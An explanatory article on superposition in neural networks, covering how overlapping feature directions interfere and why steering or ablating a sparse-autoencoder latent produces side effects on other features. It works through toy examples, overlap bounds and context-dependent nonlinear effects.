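# Interference between superposed features and the side effects of editing them

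## What are superposed features, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". When features outnumber dimensions, the directions that represent them must overlap, so the value of one feature disturbs the values that later parts of the network read for others. This is called interference. It matters in practice because researchers now edit features directly, turning one up or down while a language model runs to change what the model writes. An edit along one direction also affects the features whose directions overlap with it.

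Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the modern form of the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and linked it to compressed sensing, an older branch of mathematics. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in language models and separated several terms that people commonly confuse. The 2022 model is still the usual starting point. For example, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on it.

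### Features as directions

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, and its state at any layer is a list of numbers called the activation vector. A language model computes one such vector per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A vector of $m$ numbers is a point in $m$-dimensional space.

In the linear picture, each feature $i$ has a fixed vector $w_i$ in that space, its feature direction, and a strength $f_i$ that varies from input to input. The activation vector is the sum

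$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. On any one input most of the $f_i$ are zero. Only the step from strengths to vector is linear; whether a text is French remains a complicated function of the text. The best-known evidence for the picture is the arithmetic of word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add an argument from design: most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

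A readout is the value that a later part of the network obtains for a feature. The simplest one takes the inner product of $h$ with the feature's own direction. For directions of length one this gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference. Perpendicular directions have an inner product of zero, so they add no interference. The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of directions, and its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps.

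This account of trained networks is a hypothesis with known limits. Shi and colleagues cite quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) multiplied a layer's activations in an image classifier by a constant, without changing their direction, and the classification changed from cougar to cheetah. A direction seems to keep its meaning only within some range of magnitudes, and an edit can push the activations out of that range.

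### Why share dimensions at all

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with $m$ for a fixed tolerance. Whether a network benefits from using more than $m$ directions for its features depends on how often those features are active.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is independently on with probability $p$ and off otherwise. The features have opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$ is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on. This scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and both look absent, which produces two errors with probability $p^2$. The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and treat the second as always absent, which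 produces one error with probability $p$. Sharing therefore averages $2p^2$ errors per input, compared with $p$ for the alternative, and is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$ it makes one fiftieth as many errors. The scheme depends on reading the two signs separately, since the best purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

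Elhage and colleagues let training find such arrangements. They generated lists of $n$ artificial features, each zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and trained a network to squeeze the list through fewer than $n$ numbers and recover it. A matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions, does the squeezing. The network reads the features back along the same directions, adds a bias to each, and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

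$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$. Without the ReLU, the loss takes roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows with the overlaps between them, and in a purely linear network that growth always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, this can change. When a single feature is active, a negative overlap produces a negative reading for some other feature, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero, so it causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes the readings produced by small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the genuine signals too.

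With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, which features the network represents depends closely on sparsity. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, spread out as a pentagon. A feature can therefore be dropped, superposed or given its own dimension. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports the same progression in a larger toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, which drops most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or less and represents all of them at 0.98 or more.

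In a regular pentagon of unit directions, neighbours overlap by about 0.31 and the remaining pairs by about −0.81. For $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps (counting each pair in both orders) must add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. The pentagon's total is 7.5, the minimum for five directions in two dimensions. Training can move overlap from one pair of features to another, but it cannot eliminate overlap while the network keeps all five features at full length.

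Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues provided the early evidence from language models by studying seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security". Single neurons fired on the phrase but also on many unrelated ones, while the summed activity of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. This is the pattern we would expect if features share neurons. They did not count the features, but argue that features outnumber neurons because a model handles an enormous number of names and phrases.

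### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Black and colleagues show that one neuron in an image classifier fires for both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

If two features in two dimensions each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the readout of the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Setting one of these neurons to zero damages both features, but an edit along one feature's direction doesn't change the other's readout. A side effect of editing a neuron therefore doesn't prove that features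 are in superposition.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron and training kept them there, even though the networks were wide enough to give every feature its own direction. According to Gurnee and colleagues, examining a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but superposition is a property of the whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than dimensions.

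### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Suppose that features A and B are either on or off and that their unit directions overlap by 0.3. If A is on and B is off, the readout for A is 1 and the readout for B is 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues call this alternating interference. The network has to filter out the 0.3 as noise, which a threshold at 0.5 can do.

If both are on, both readouts are 1.3. This is simultaneous interference, and it is harder to handle. A later layer must respond to 1.3 as it does to 1, rather than as if A were stronger, and must still treat 0.3 as zero. The usual nonlinearities in a language model are poorly suited to producing a response that rises and then stays flat.

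The two kinds of interference also differ in frequency. For independent features that are each active with probability $p$, alternating interference occurs in proportion to $p$ and simultaneous interference in proportion to $p^2$. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so as features get rarer, the benefit and the harm from alternating interference fall at the same rate, while the harm from simultaneous interference becomes negligible. Two-word phrases are an extreme case with no simultaneous interference, since only one of them can end at a given token.

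Even features with well-spaced directions can become impossible to recover when they are active together. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. When all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the vector produced when none is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. An edit can create such combinations, deliberately or accidentally, by activating a feature in text where it would normally be inactive.

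### Estimating the features with a sparse autoencoder

In a toy model the feature directions are columns of a matrix that anyone can print. In a trained language model nobody knows them. The most common way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on a large collection of the model's activation vectors. It has two halves. The encoder turns $h$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $z_j$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ as a weighted sum:

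$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e .$$

Each position $j$ in the list is a latent, and the vector $d_j$ is its decoder direction. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the error $e$ is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. There are more latents than dimensions, often many times more. Training penalises the error while keeping most latents at zero on any one input. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives a typical rule of at most $K$ active latents per sample.

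People then label a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires, but a latent is only an estimate of a feature, so editing the latent is not the same as editing the feature. Training rewards only accurate reconstructions that use few latents, and doesn't check that a latent matches something the model uses. An autoencoder can split one feature across several latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that a decoder direction can also be exactly right while the encoder never fires when the feature is present. Reconstruction alone also doesn't settle which dictionary is right, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares pairs of trained autoencoders to see how well their directions agree, and also tests them on artificial data built from 4,096 known concepts.

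### The edits

Five edits recur in this literature. In the table, $d_j$ has length one, $\alpha$ and $c$ are numbers the editor chooses, and $d_k$ belongs to a second latent.

| Edit | New activation vector | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction (steering) | $h + \alpha d_j$ | Pushing the output towards a topic, language or tone, or away from it |
| Clamping a latent to a value | $h + (c - z_j)\, d_j$ | Holding a latent at one strength whatever the input |
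| Subtracting a latent's contribution | $h - z_j d_j$ | Testing whether a behaviour depends on the latent |
| Projecting a direction out | $h - (d_j \cdot h)\, d_j$ | Removing everything that lies along the direction |
| Swapping one latent for another | $h - z_j d_j + z_j d_k$ | Replacing one concept with another, say French with German |

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations on every input. *SALVE* (2025) steers an image classifier by adding decoder directions, with signs chosen to suppress one class, and removing the edit restores the original model. Clamping sets the latent to a fixed value $c$, so the size of the change depends on the input. With $c = 5$, a latent at 8 drops by 3 and a latent at 0 rises by 5, so the same setting can suppress a concept in some contexts and amplify it in others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*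 (2026) uses plain addition for this reason.

Subtraction and projection are both called ablation, but they remove different amounts. Subtracting a latent's contribution is the same as clamping the latent to zero, so it changes nothing where the latent is inactive. Projection removes everything along $d_j$, including what overlapping features contribute, so it can change the activation even where the latent is inactive. Mean-ablation, a milder variant, sets the latent to its average value instead of zero.

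Running the model on the autoencoder's edited reconstruction drops the error $e$, so the output mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of a poor reconstruction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the error term in every edit, as do the formulas in the table.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any unintended change that an edit causes, whether in other features or in behaviour. What counts as a side effect therefore depends on what the editor intended. Someone who switches off "French" expects French articles and verb endings to become less likely, but would consider a drop in the model's accuracy on Italian a side effect.

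The precision of an edit is easy to measure when the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses inputs with one active feature, sets the matching latent to zero, and divides the drop in the target feature by the average change in all the others. A large ratio means the edit was precise, while a ratio near 1 means the target changed about as much as the other features did on average.

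The true features of a language model are unknown, so experimenters instead measure an edit's effects on latents in later layers or on the output. Gurnee and colleagues measured the output when they fixed a single "French" neuron at zero. Prediction loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Loss on other kinds of text barely changed. The edit seems to have had few side effects, but average loss can't rule them out, because a rare feature could lose its readout entirely and barely shift the average.

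Suppose a developer has found a latent for French and wants a model to stop slipping into French in its answers. She has the autoencoder's dictionary, the model's weights and plenty of sample text. She would like to know what else the edit will change before she makes it, because testing the model afterward covers only the inputs and behaviours she thinks to check.

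## What happens to the other features when one is edited?

In the linear picture, the developer can calculate part of the answer before she runs anything. Suppose that her edit adds $\alpha$ units of feature $j$, which changes the activation vector from $h$ to $h + \alpha w_j$. The readout of feature $i$ then becomes

$$w_i \cdot (h + \alpha w_j) = w_i \cdot h + \alpha\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

When feature $j$ is edited, each feature's readout changes by $\alpha$ times its overlap with feature $j$. Feature $j$ has an overlap of 1 with itself, so its readout rises by $\alpha$, as intended. The readout of any other feature rises or falls according to the sign of its overlap, and stays the same only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to $w_j$. Column $j$ of the Gram matrix, multiplied by $\alpha$, gives all of these changes.

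The change does not depend on the vector $h$, so each linear readout shifts by the same amount on every input. But later layers apply nonlinearities to those readouts, so the visible effect depends on each readout's value before the edit.

### Three directions in a plane

In the previous section's example, the three unit directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. The network applies a ReLU to each feature's linear readout. Adding one unit of feature 2 changes the linear readouts by (−0.5, 1, −0.5).

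| Active before the edit | Edit | Linear readouts after it | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Add 1 unit of feature 2 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | None | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | Add 1 unit of feature 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | Add −2 units of feature 2 | (2, −2.5, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0.5) |

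On the empty input, the edit appears to work perfectly because the ReLU zeroes the negative values that the edit gives features 1 and 3. When feature 1 is active, the same edit leaves features 1 and 2 at 0.5 instead of the intended 1. It lowers feature 1 from 1 and raises feature 2's readout from −0.5, where interference from feature 1 had put it.

The last row shows the effect of trying to suppress feature 2 by steering against it on an input where it is absent. Feature 2's readout is zero both before and after the edit, so the edit doesn't suppress anything. But feature 2's overlaps with the other features are negative, so steering against it raises their readouts, and the ReLU lets the positive values through. Feature 1's readout doubles, and feature 3 becomes active although it is absent from the input.

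### Subtraction, projection and the wrong amount

The two kinds of ablation behave differently in this example. Suppose again that only feature 1 is active. Subtracting feature 2's contribution changes nothing, because its true strength is zero. Projecting out $w_2$ removes the −0.5 that feature 1 contributes along that direction. The new vector is $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, so the readout of feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.75.

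When only feature $i$ is active, projecting out $w_j$ multiplies feature $i$'s readout by $1 - (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. An overlap of 0.3 reduces the readout by 9%, while an overlap of 0.02 reduces it by 0.04%. The side effects of projection therefore fall mostly on the edited feature's close neighbours.

Subtraction avoids this damage only if the editor knows how strongly the feature is active. The natural estimate is the readout, which interference distorts. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the ReLU readouts are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting feature 2 at its true strength of 1 leaves $w_1$ and gives readouts of (1, 0, 0). Feature 1's readout rises from 0.5 to 1 because feature 2 no longer interferes with it.

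An editor who trusts the readout subtracts only $0.5\,w_2$. That leaves $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, with readouts of (0.75, 0, 0). Feature 2 reads zero, so the ablation seems to have worked, but half of the feature is still in the vector and lowers the readout of feature 1. A later layer that reads feature 2 along a slightly different direction could pick up the remaining half. Subtracting a feature's linear readout is the same as projecting out its direction, which always brings that readout to zero, however much of the feature remains.

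Positive overlaps produce the opposite error. Features A and B from the previous section have an overlap of 0.3, so both read 1.3 when both are active. Subtracting 1.3 units of B leaves −0.3 units of B in the vector, and A then reads 0.91 instead of the 1 that a correct subtraction would give.

In a language model, the editor subtracts a latent's value $z_j$ instead, and the encoder that computes this value adds its own errors. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports an extreme case in its synthetic experiments. The toy model had 32 features and 8 dimensions, and after training it represented 22 of the features well. Two of these, features 1 and 8, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one latent for the line they shared, and because latents cannot be negative, that latent fired on every sample containing feature 1 and on none containing only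 feature 8. Zeroing the latent therefore had no effect on samples containing only feature 8.

Steering through the same kind of latent worked well, however. Across five such opposite pairs, pushing the latent in the correct direction moved the silent feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average, while ablation had exactly zero measured effect. These results come from one independent author working on artificial data, but the geometry behind them is simple. An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the feature is absent or that the latent's direction is irrelevant to it. Projecting out the shared direction would remove both feature 8 and feature 1.

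Predicting how an edit changes a latent's value also requires more than the Gram matrix. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that an encoder's directions usually differ from the decoder's. If $v_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, adding $\alpha d_j$ changes the score that decides whether latent $i$ fires by $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot d_j)$. These products need not be symmetric, so editing latent A can disturb latent B strongly while editing B barely disturbs A, which a table of decoder overlaps can't show. The formula at the start of this section assumes a tied readout, in which the network reads and writes each feature along the same direction.

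### Why the overlaps cannot all be small

It would help if a network could simply keep its overlaps tiny. For any one pair it can, but the squared overlaps of $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions have the minimum total given earlier:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

*Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short proof that uses only the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions. The Gram matrix's eigenvalues add up to $d$ because its diagonal consists of $d$ ones, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because the matrix comes from vectors with only $m$ coordinates.

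So at most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and they sum to $d$. The sum of their squares is smallest when each equals $d/m$, which gives $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $d^2/m - d$ for the squared overlaps, which is the bound. For the three directions in the plane, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Their squares add up to 4.5, and subtracting the 3 from the diagonal leaves 1.5, the sum of six squared overlaps of 1/4 each.

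A bound on the largest overlap follows at once. There are $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one, so

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

This is the first of a family of bounds that L. R. Welch published in 1974. He was interested in communication systems where many signals share one channel and similar signals get confused. According to Datta and colleagues, a set of directions reaches the bound on the largest overlap only if the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal and every pair overlaps by the same amount. The three directions at 120 degrees meet both conditions, and their largest overlap is the minimum, 0.5. The pentagon has equal eigenvalues but unequal overlaps, so its largest overlap is 0.81, above the lower bound of 0.61.

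Shi and colleagues show that reading features along better directions than the ones the network writes them in seems to reduce interference a great deal. For features that vary independently and equally, with directions that meet the minimum total interference, the best linear readout has a squared error $d/m$ times smaller than reading along the writing directions.

But much of that gain comes from scaling down the readouts. In the three-direction example, the best readout returns only 2/3 of a feature's true strength and picks up −1/3 from each neighbour, so the interference is still half the signal. More generally, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that once each linear readout is scaled to return its own feature at full strength, the mean squared interference is at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$, whichever reading directions the network uses.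 Different reading directions can still reduce interference for some features while increasing it for others, which may help a lot if only a few features matter.

### 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model whose activation vectors each contain 2,304 numbers. These sizes are typical, and we can use them to calculate values for the bounds.

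The mean squared overlap must be at least $(65{,}536 - 2{,}304)/(2{,}304 \times 65{,}535)$, or about 0.00042, so a typical overlap is at least the square root of that, about 0.02. An edit that raises one readout by 1 would shift a typical other readout up or down by only about 0.02.

But there are 65,535 other readouts. Their squared changes per unit edit sum to at least $(d-m)/m$, or about 27.4, averaged over the choice of edited feature. The square root is about 5.2, so the combined disturbance is more than five times as large as the intended change. The intended change accounts for at most about 3.5% of the total squared change across all the readouts. These are averages, so editing a particular feature may cause less disturbance, but editing the others must then cause more on average.

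Real dictionaries seem close to this minimum when each feature has its best available readout. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released decoder matrices and found mean squared interference 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. At 20%, the figure of 5.2 would become about 5.7. The tied readout may be noisier than the best one, so these figures are still lower limits for tied readouts.

Even random directions of the same number and dimension came within 0.05% of the minimum. Autoencoders trained on a copy of a language model with random weights came within 0.7% of it in all ten layers where the comparison was possible. The excess in the released dictionaries therefore seems to reflect something the trained model had learned, rather than the fitting of an autoencoder.

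The factor of 5.2 depends on how many readouts we count. A dictionary with 16,384 latents would give at least 2.5 for the same model and the same edit, and the activation vector moves by exactly $\alpha$ in both cases. The factor of 5.2 reflects a real disturbance to the model only if the model reads 65,536 features along those directions, and latents are only estimates of features. Even then, most of the disturbance consists of very small changes to inactive features, which a network has ways of discarding.

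A trained representation can also place its overlaps where they rarely matter. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\; \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

the overlap multiplied by the average product of the two strengths. If two latents are never active on the same input, the average is zero and the overlap has no effect on ordinary text. They show mathematically that a simplified autoencoder, with tied weights of length one and no biases, tends to make directions perpendicular when the latents are active together, and has no such reason to separate the others. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, constrained autoencoders did reduce overlap selectively among latents that are active together.

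Steering can undo this protection. Adding $\alpha d_j$ to every input strengthens latent $j$, so the average product becomes $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[z_i]$. The second term is positive for any latent $i$ that is ever active, including latents that never occur with $j$ in normal text. An overlap that was harmless during training then shifts the readout whenever latent $i$ fires.

### What thresholds remove

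A threshold, such as the earlier one at 0.5, can remove many small disturbances completely. For example, a change of 0.02 to an absent feature disappears. Borobia and colleagues therefore distinguish recovering the features' exact strengths from deciding which features are on. A linear readout can't recover all the exact strengths when features outnumber dimensions, but a threshold can still identify which features are on without error if interference never pushes a readout across it.

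In the toy experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 22 well-represented features share 8 dimensions. If their directions had length one and the readouts were linear, removing one feature would change the others on average by at least 5.6% as much as the target, so the ratio of target change to average change in the others would be at most 18. With a ReLU and a bias, the median measured ratio was about 134 in the better of two autoencoders, so the nonlinearity evidently hides most of the disturbance. However, each test input contained only one active feature, which is the easiest case for a threshold to handle.

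A threshold offers much less protection to features that are already active. An active feature's readout is above the threshold, so a change to it passes through, as it did when feature 1 fell from 1 to 0.5. The change may not affect a later layer that depends only on whether the feature is on, but it will affect one that uses the feature's strength.

The number of other features switched on also depends on the strength of the edit, and it can rise abruptly. Suppose that 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions are random and that a feature counts as on when its readout exceeds 0.5. The overlaps between directions then follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.021. If no features are active in the input, adding 5 units of one feature would be very unlikely to switch on any other (the expected number is about 0.05), while adding 10 units would switch on about 540. Doubling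 the edit only doubles the change in each readout, but that is enough to push hundreds of them past the threshold.

Interference that is already present uses up part of the margin, so an edit that is safe on an empty input can be unsafe on an ordinary one. Suppose that 20 other features are active at strength 1, with the same random directions. Their interference alone would almost never switch on an absent feature, and the expected number of false activations is 0.003. Adding 5 units of another feature, which was safe on an empty input, raises that number to about 11 because the two sources of interference combine.

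Real feature directions are not random, and related features tend to overlap more than this calculation assumes, so the first features to cross a threshold are likely to be close neighbours of the edited one. These calculations also model only a single threshold, while a language model has many layers of nonlinear steps, which is the main reason context matters so much.

### A bound on the change in the output

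The developer ultimately cares about the model's output. Miller and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the overlaps to the output by comparing two imaginary models that receive the same edit. The ideal model reads every feature's true strength, so the edit affects the output only through the chosen feature. The other model reads each feature along that feature's direction and picks up interference.

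Write $f$ for the list of true feature strengths and $G$ for the Gram matrix. The second model then reads $Gf$ instead of $f$. Both models apply the same matrix $A$ to what they read, which produces the output parameters. In a language model these would be the logits, the scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Let $Y^{(j)}$ and $\hat{Y}^{(j)}$ be the probabilities from the ideal and the interfering model after an edit adds $\alpha$ to feature $j$. The theorem states that

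$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|Y^{(j)} - \hat{Y}^{(j)}\big\|^2 \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|(G-I)f\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\, \alpha^2\,(d-1)\,\mu .$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mu$ is the mean squared coherence, the average squared overlap across all pairs.

The first term measures the baseline interference $(G-I)f$, which the features cause one another before any edit, since $G-I$ contains only the overlaps. The second term comes from the edit. By the readout formula at the start of the section, adding $\alpha$ to feature $j$ changes each of the other readouts by $\alpha$ times that feature's overlap with $j$. The sum of the squares of these changes, averaged over $j$, is $\alpha^2(d-1)\mu$.

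The proof has three steps. The logits of the two models differ by $A(G-I)$ applied to the edited strengths, and the length of that difference is at most $\|A\|$ times the length of the interference. After softmax, the probabilities differ by at most half as much as the logits. Finally, the squared length of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths, which separates the old interference from the new.

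Under additional assumptions the result becomes simpler. If exactly $K$ features are active, chosen at random, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the whole bound is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\,(d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \alpha^2).$$

Mean squared coherence now multiplies both terms, so halving it halves the bound. With 20 active features of variance 1, the edit's term is larger than the baseline when $\alpha$ is above about 4.5. But the assumption of zero average strength fits typical sparse autoencoders poorly, because their latents are never negative.

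The main theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it needs other strong ones. All directions must have length one, the activation vector must be exactly a sum of features, the readout must be tied, and the map from the readouts to the logits must be linear. The linear map leaves out every threshold discussed above and everything that later layers do. In Miller and colleagues' own experiments, the edit comes after layer 13 of 26, so half of a nonlinear network still lies between the edit and the output.

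The overlap bounds also limit how useful the theorem can be. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, $(d-1)\mu$ is at least 27.4, so the edit's term is at least $13.7\,\|A\|^2\alpha^2$. Once $\|A\|\alpha$ passes about 0.38, the bound exceeds 2, which is the largest possible squared distance between two lists of probabilities. An edit meant to move even one logit by 1 has $\|A\|\alpha$ of at least 1, so with this many directions and dimensions, the theorem doesn't rule out any possible gap for such an edit.

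Miller and colleagues tested the bound on a much smaller example, with 12 directions in 8 dimensions and a random matrix $A$. They compared dictionaries with coherences of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855. Lower coherence gave a smaller mismatch, but they report that the actual mismatch stayed well below the bounds. The experiment supports using coherence to compare dictionaries in this linear setting, but it doesn't show that coherence predicts the size of an effect.

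An upper bound limits how large the gap can be, but the true gap may be anywhere below it. A dictionary with a higher bound can therefore produce a smaller gap than one with a lower bound. The theorem also bounds the whole distance from an ideal model, including interference that existed before the edit. A trained model may have adapted to that interference, and a developer usually wants to know how the edited model differs from the original rather than from an ideal one.

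In the example with three directions in the plane, the side effects of an edit depend on its sign. Adding one unit of feature 2 to an empty input gives ReLU readouts of (0, 1, 0), a clean edit. Subtracting one unit gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which switches on two features that should be off. The theorem's edit term is the same for both because it contains $\alpha^2$. The developer could replace the average coherence with the actual squared overlaps in her French latent's column, as the proof allows. The result would be specific to that latent, but it would still be the same whether she meant to turn French up or down.

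## Why does the same edit have different effects in different contexts?

In the linear picture, adding $\alpha$ units of feature $j$ shifts the readout of feature $i$ by $\alpha\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$ on every input. In a language model the shift also depends on the text, because many nonlinear steps lie between the edit and the features that later layers compute. Let $\phi_i(h)$ be the value of feature $i$ at some later layer when the activation vector at the edited layer is $h$. For a small edit along a direction $d_j$,

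$$\phi_i(h + \alpha d_j) - \phi_i(h) \;\approx\; \alpha\, \nabla \phi_i(h) \cdot d_j .$$

The gradient $\nabla \phi_i(h)$ lists how fast feature $i$ changes as each coordinate of $h$ changes. For a linear readout, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, and the estimate reduces to the overlap formula. For a nonlinear readout, the gradient varies with $h$, so editing along the same direction has different effects at different values of $h$. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses this estimate only to motivate the statistics it examines and does not test the estimate itself.

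Multiplication is enough to make the gradient vary. Gemma and Llama models contain layers that multiply two numbers, each computed from the activation vector. Suppose a later feature has the value $\phi = pq$, where $p = w_p \cdot h$ and $q = w_q \cdot h$. (The real layers also pass one factor through a nonlinearity.) The gradient is then $q\,w_p + p\,w_q$. If $d_j$ overlaps with $w_p$ by 0.3 and is perpendicular to $w_q$, the edit changes $\phi$ by $0.3\,\alpha q$. Although the overlap is 0.3 in every text, $\phi$ rises by $0.6\,\alpha$ where $q = 2$, stays the same where $q = 0$, and falls by $0.3\,\alpha$ where $q = -1$.

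### Two edits at once

The next term in the expansion shows what happens when someone makes two edits together. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $\phi_i$ at $h$, the table of rates at which the gradient itself changes. Adding $\alpha d_j + \beta d_k$ changes feature $i$ by approximately

$$\alpha\, \nabla\phi_i \cdot d_j + \beta\, \nabla\phi_i \cdot d_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, d_j^{\top} H d_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\, d_k^{\top} H d_k + \alpha\beta\, d_j^{\top} H d_k .$$

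Testing the edits separately and adding the results gives every term except the last. In the product example with $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, raising $p$ by 1 adds 3 to the product and raising $q$ by 1 adds 2, but doing both adds 6. The extra 1 is the cross term. It appears even if $w_p$ and $w_q$ are perpendicular, so a table of overlaps does not show it.

The same cross term describes how context changes an edit's effect. If the text has already activated feature $k$ at strength $\beta$, the effect of editing $j$ differs by about $\alpha\beta\, d_j^{\top} H d_k$ from its effect without $k$. The change is the same whether the text or an earlier edit activated $k$. Measuring all the cross terms is impractical because a dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, and each term changes with $h$.

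The squared terms also matter for a single edit. To first order, removing a latent's contribution and doubling it have equal and opposite effects, but the squared term has the same sign in both cases. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lindsey (2024) found that ablating a latent affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. Dampening the latent changed the output distribution almost as much as ablating it.

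### Readers below their threshold

Both expansions describe the model only very close to $h$, so they can miss the effect of a threshold. Suppose a later feature has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5)$, where $r$ is a linear readout. While $r$ is below 0.5, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so the expansions predict no effect from an edit of any size, even if the edit raises $r$ above 0.5.

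How large an edit must be to have an effect varies from text to text, because interference already present uses up part of the margin. Edits that have no effect when tested separately can also have one when combined. If $r$ starts at 0.2, two edits that each add 0.2 do nothing alone, but together they raise $r$ to 0.6 and switch the feature on.

Removing a latent gradually can reveal this kind of response. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents for a network that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional shapes. They ran 848,000 ablations on 53,000 objects, each time removing the latent's contribution in steps of 5%. The error in the rebuilt shape typically rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The steep rise was sharper for ablations that did more damage overall.

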